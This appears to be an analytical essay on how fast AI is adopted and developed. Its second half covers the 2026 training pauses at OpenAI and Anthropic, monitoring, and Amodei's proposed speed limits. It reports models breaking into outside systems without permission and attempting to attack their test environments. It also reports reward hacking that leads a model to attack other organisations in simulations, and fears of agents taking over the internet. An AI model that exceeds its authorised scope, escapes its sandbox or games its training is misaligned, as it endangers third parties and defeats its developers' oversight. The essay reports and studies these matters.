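Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor have based a general theory, "AI as normal technology", on the gap between what AI can do and what changes as a result. By "normal" they mean that AI will affect the economy through the same slow stages as earlier technologies. The name is a little misleading, since they expect AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution did.

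*What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) reproduces Narayanan's keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, in which he described four stages. First, models gain a capability. Companies then turn it into a product, such as a coding agent. Next, early users learn what the product is good for. Finally, organisations, jobs and laws change to take advantage of it. He expects this last stage to take decades.

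Narayanan compares the adoption of AI to that of electricity. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric power, because they kept the belts and shafts that carried power around the building. The large gains came about forty years later, after they had rearranged factories around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers. Narayanan thinks this kind of reorganization has hardly begun for AI, even in software.

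Narayanan applies the theory to software engineering by dividing the job into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. Delivery includes testing, maintenance and understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. AI shortens only the building, and he suspects that the other two parts are growing. The company that doubled its pull requests fits this description well, since review became the problem as soon as code became easy to write.

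Adoption figures also fit the theory, as long as the stages are considered separately. He and his colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which more than 70% of developers said they used AI every day. Yet in February, METR put the share of GitHub commits written by Claude Code, one of the leading agents, at about 4%. Daily use of some AI tool had become normal well before any one agent wrote much of the world's code. Across the whole economy, most executives in the survey that Cunningham's group cites had seen no effect on productivity, and without a productivity gain it is hard to see where higher profits would come from.

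AI companies' sales have grown about threefold a year, but sales measure what customers pay for AI, which can rise much faster than what they get from it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, partly because it was replacing Cursor, which the company was phasing out. Over the same months, pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

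The spending can still make sense. Claude Code fees were $856 for about 44 pull requests, or about $19 each, which is little compared with an engineer's pay. Fast sales and slow effects on output can continue together for some time if the tool is cheap compared with the people who use it.

The estimate of decades is the weakest part of the theory. An electric motor could not deliver its full value until someone rebuilt the factory, and factories last a long time. A software company can change its rules for code review in an afternoon, and the company with the doubling target moved most of its review to machines within months. That change is small compared with the assembly line, and it may be a bad one, but it is the kind of reorganisation that is supposed to be slowest. Hospitals and courts will surely take longer, so there is little reason to expect all organisations to change at the same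 speed.

Narayanan's own evidence suggests a better reason for delay, which is that agents are unreliable. His group measured how consistently agents behave, how well they handle small changes and whether they detect their own failures. Over about two years, models' accuracy rose dramatically, but these measures of reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. If unreliability is what holds customers back, adoption could speed up rather suddenly once agents become more reliable, but better agents won't help much if the obstacle is that customers' organisations are hard to change.

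### Laboratories can adopt their own tools at once

AI companies face almost none of the obstacles that slow adoption in the wider economy. Their employees can use a model before anyone else can buy it, as Sumner did with Fable 5, and they know the tools and want to use them. Much of their code is for experiments that may need to run only once and have no outside customers, so less of the work goes into delivery. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore weak evidence that AI research is slow.

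How much a laboratory gains from extra code is still uncertain. Kwa (2026) estimates the gain for Anthropic's researchers from the eightfold growth in merged code per person. His simplest formula assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and takes the square root of the growth in code, which gives a gain of a factor of 2.8.

The GitHub data offer a rough test of the method. Lines of code grew 17.3-fold, so the formula predicts a 4.2-fold gain, or 2.6-fold if coding was only a third of the work. Releases grew 1.3-fold. Even allowing for the faults of releases as a measure, the formula seems to overestimate how much progress the extra code produced.

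Kwa anticipates the main reasons. AI may write more lines for the same function, and people may ask it for code they barely need. He corrects for wordiness using METR's 2025 trial and allows for AI helping less with important code, which lowers his estimate to between 1.84 and 2.08. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Anthropic's data also supports his case in a way that GitHub's can't. Code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 8 times by the second quarter of 2026. AI was already writing most of the code before that rise, so a change in style explains little of it.

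A better measure is the finished product, which app-store data track for ordinary software. A laboratory's product is a more capable model. METR's November assessment found, Infobae reports, that the pace of model improvement had roughly doubled. If that estimate is right, far more of the gain reaches the finished product at Anthropic than on GitHub.

Narayanan says that his framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks with the past, and he takes the companies' plans seriously. But he disputes the assumption that the rest would follow automatically. His example in AI as Normal Technology is medicine. Clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years and need thousands of patients, so a cure designed in an afternoon would still reach most people a decade later.

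Both sides could be right, in which case the gap between the AI that laboratories have and the AI that the economy uses will grow. That gap wouldn't reduce the risk of misuse, because an attacker needs a capable model but not a reorganised industry. It might eventually slow the laboratories too, because customers help pay for their chips. A company that spends $856 a month on each developer will at some point ask whether the extra pull requests have made it any money.

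## The training pauses of 2026: unsafe behaviour as a brake

AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as it is trained, if they trust it. In 2026 they sometimes lacked that trust. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training after models under development or testing gained access to outside computer systems without permission.

### What the companies held back

OpenAI acted first, after the break-in at Hugging Face in July. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It was also cautious because its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, seemed able to attack well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that it could, and reports that the company held back its largest reinforcement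 learning run until 28 August.

Anthropic disclosed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Less than two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported Anthropic's view that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. The two statements are compatible, because Anthropic paused some environments and not the models as a whole. Still, anyone who relied on the Axios report would have thought Anthropic was carrying on as usual.

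OpenAI's next pause was shorter but covered more of its work. After another incident on 20 September, it stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

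That was a setback, since GPT-6 Astra had done well in such tests. In one, OpenAI gave models extremely hard cybersecurity tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Evidently, a model can behave worse than its predecessor, so the companies may face the same problem with every generation.

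| What the company held back | Kind of delay | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Training | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest reinforcement learning run | Training | More than two weeks, until 28 August |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Training and use | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Training | Several weeks, some of them longer |
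| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Training | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Shelved in September |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities | Use | Open only to a group of testers at first |
| Anthropic: newest models in research on better models | Use | The first 14 days after training |

### The cost in time

OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, but its largest training run was on hold for longer. If OpenAI stopped that run in late July, soon after the break-in, the hold lasted about five weeks, and the September pause would bring the total to between six and seven weeks. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, 25 days of progress is about one point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and seven weeks is nearly two points. These figures probably overstate the lost progress, because smaller training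 runs and other research continued.

The investigation of the break-in was cheap. It probably took $4 million to $15 million worth of computing, according to experts cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If each processor costs $2 an hour to rent, the investigation took as much computing as that training run used in one to three days.

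Monitoring may delay AI development more than the pauses do. OpenAI now runs automated monitors over its more capable models when they train or take tests with tools, and it estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used for the monitored inference. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference, because a model has to attempt each task many times. If a company had to monitor everything it ran, the same chips would do a sixth less work. With computing power growing 3.3-fold a year, it would take about eight weeks to make up the loss, or four weeks if only half the work needed monitoring. The monitors take up this computing for as long as the company keeps them, but its growth rate falls only if the percentage added by monitoring keeps rising.

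In the spring, before the summer's incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

### New products during the pause

Customers would hardly have noticed that OpenAI had stopped training. It released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days into the pause. On 29 September it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI describes as close to Astra in coding, computer use and professional work at a fifth of the price. The same day it held a developer conference with more than 20 major announcements. A company can still sell models it has already trained during a pause, so new products can keep appearing for weeks or months while work on their successors is paused.

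OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this three weeks later. Before resuming, it had teams of its own agents look for ways out of its training environments, and it repaired the previously unknown software flaws they found. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that such tests are now part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed.

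OpenAI's frontier models now train without an internet connection and practise on a stored copy of the web. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI did not explain what those safeguards would look like. The company says that training and most testing don't need the live internet, and if that is right, it loses little from the restriction.

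OpenAI therefore set the conditions for resuming training and decided itself that it had met them. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

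On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a new Sol. If customers would otherwise have had GPT-6.1 Astra sometime in October, they waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a better Astra. *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), a Romanian news report, mentions additional filters for certain cybersecurity requests. Such filters deal with what customers ask for, which is a different problem from a model exceeding its instructions.

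### A brake the companies can release

OpenAI ended its September pause by deciding to resume, whereas a company that runs short of electricity has to wait for a power station or a grid connection. A pause is much easier to end than a shortage of chips, but much harder to forecast, because it depends on what a few executives think of the risk and on what their competitors are doing.

If a company is two months ahead of its rivals and stops for six weeks, it keeps its whole lead if they stop too, but only about two weeks of it if it stops alone. Anthropic has had some experience of stopping alone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Competition has not eased since. Between 9 and 18 November, Anthropic, Google,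 OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba all released new flagship models, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

When models improve twice as fast, a company that pauses for six weeks gives up twice as much progress. The temptation to cut a pause short therefore grows as the systems become more capable of doing damage.

But the choice is only whether to stop. Nobody can simply decide to have trustworthy models, and the way companies train models is part of what makes them untrustworthy. A flawed scoring program can teach a model to cheat. To see how far this can go, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model was then willing to attack other organisations' systems to succeed at its task. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave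 as much.

Much of the recent progress and some of the bad behaviour come from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. By the spring, Anthropic was building training environments faster than it could check them, because a person had to judge every one that its automated review flagged. Like the software company that doubled its pull requests, it had too few human reviewers. It froze all changes to the environments for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10% of them.

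Testing a finished model is not yet a reliable substitute for better training. Anthropic admits that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misbehaviour as severe as that seen in the summer. A company that resumes training too early may soon have to stop again, as OpenAI did less than four weeks after it restarted its largest run.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei wanted to turn these separate decisions into a common policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, he gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the break-in at Hugging Face had done little harm only because the agents involved were not more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents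 could be capable of taking over the entire internet and potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. Researchers would have had little use for the extra time, he argued, because the models of that period could not act coherently enough in the world to show the kinds of misbehaviour that matter now. Today's models can show them, and he thought even one or two more years of study would greatly reduce the danger. This answers the old objection that a pause only postpones the problem, provided companies would spend the time on safety.

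His plan had three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and their governments would seek agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The second needs help from governments, partly because the law makes it difficult for competitors to agree to slow down.

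Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Hassabis also supported the idea. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That is a much weaker commitment, because withholding a model from customers protects the public from misuse but leaves the self-improvement loop intact.

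President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", as the newsletter writer Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Jensen Huang considers talk of the singularity "made up", so presumably Amodei's first reason doesn't persuade him either. Trump didn't resist every part of the plan, however. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the White House later reached an accord with AI companies that recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

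### Fourteen days per model

In that second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei still called a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he proposed a speed limit. After training a frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. Anthropic will begin with a 14-day wait, and it exempts safety and security research.

Like any fixed delay, such a wait rules out a singularity in the mathematical sense, but its length greatly affects the speed of progress. Suppose each generation of models doubles the efficiency of AI software, needs the previous generation's help, and takes no time apart from the wait. A 14-day wait allows 26 generations a year, or a 67-million-fold gain. A 60-day wait allows six generations and a 64-fold gain, and a 90-day wait allows four generations and a 16-fold gain.

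Each generation takes much longer than two weeks to train, and researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, so Anthropic's rule will hardly slow research at its present pace. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), finds the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes that AI might need six more generations to become extremely dangerous once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, whereas the periods Amodei recommends for everyone would add 12 to 18 months.

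Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company has used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. It still accepts that there was some delay, because the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing mentioned one of more than a month, and false statements there carry legal risk. The embedded evaluators could settle such questions if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

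### Did the pauses slow AI progress?

METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving nearly twice as fast as before, over a period that includes both the April freeze and the summer pause. These interruptions didn't prevent the acceleration, but it might have been greater without them. If a company improves its models twice as fast whenever it is working, a complete stop of four weeks a year lowers the average to about 1.85 times the old pace. It would have to stop for half the year to return to the old pace.

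Some of the work during the pauses may have made the models better. A broken task wastes computing power and can reward a model for the wrong thing, so repairing the environments improves training as well as safety. This would offset part of the lost time.

There is less public evidence about OpenAI. In the company's own tests, 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than the earlier model on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, at a lower cost per task. Capability was therefore still rising after the September pause, though we can't tell from this result how much higher the score would have been with 11 more days of training.

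Anthropic's delay to pretraining could matter more, since everything a model learns later builds on that stage. But the pretraining was not due to begin until November, after METR's team had finished its work, so any effect will appear only in 2027 models.
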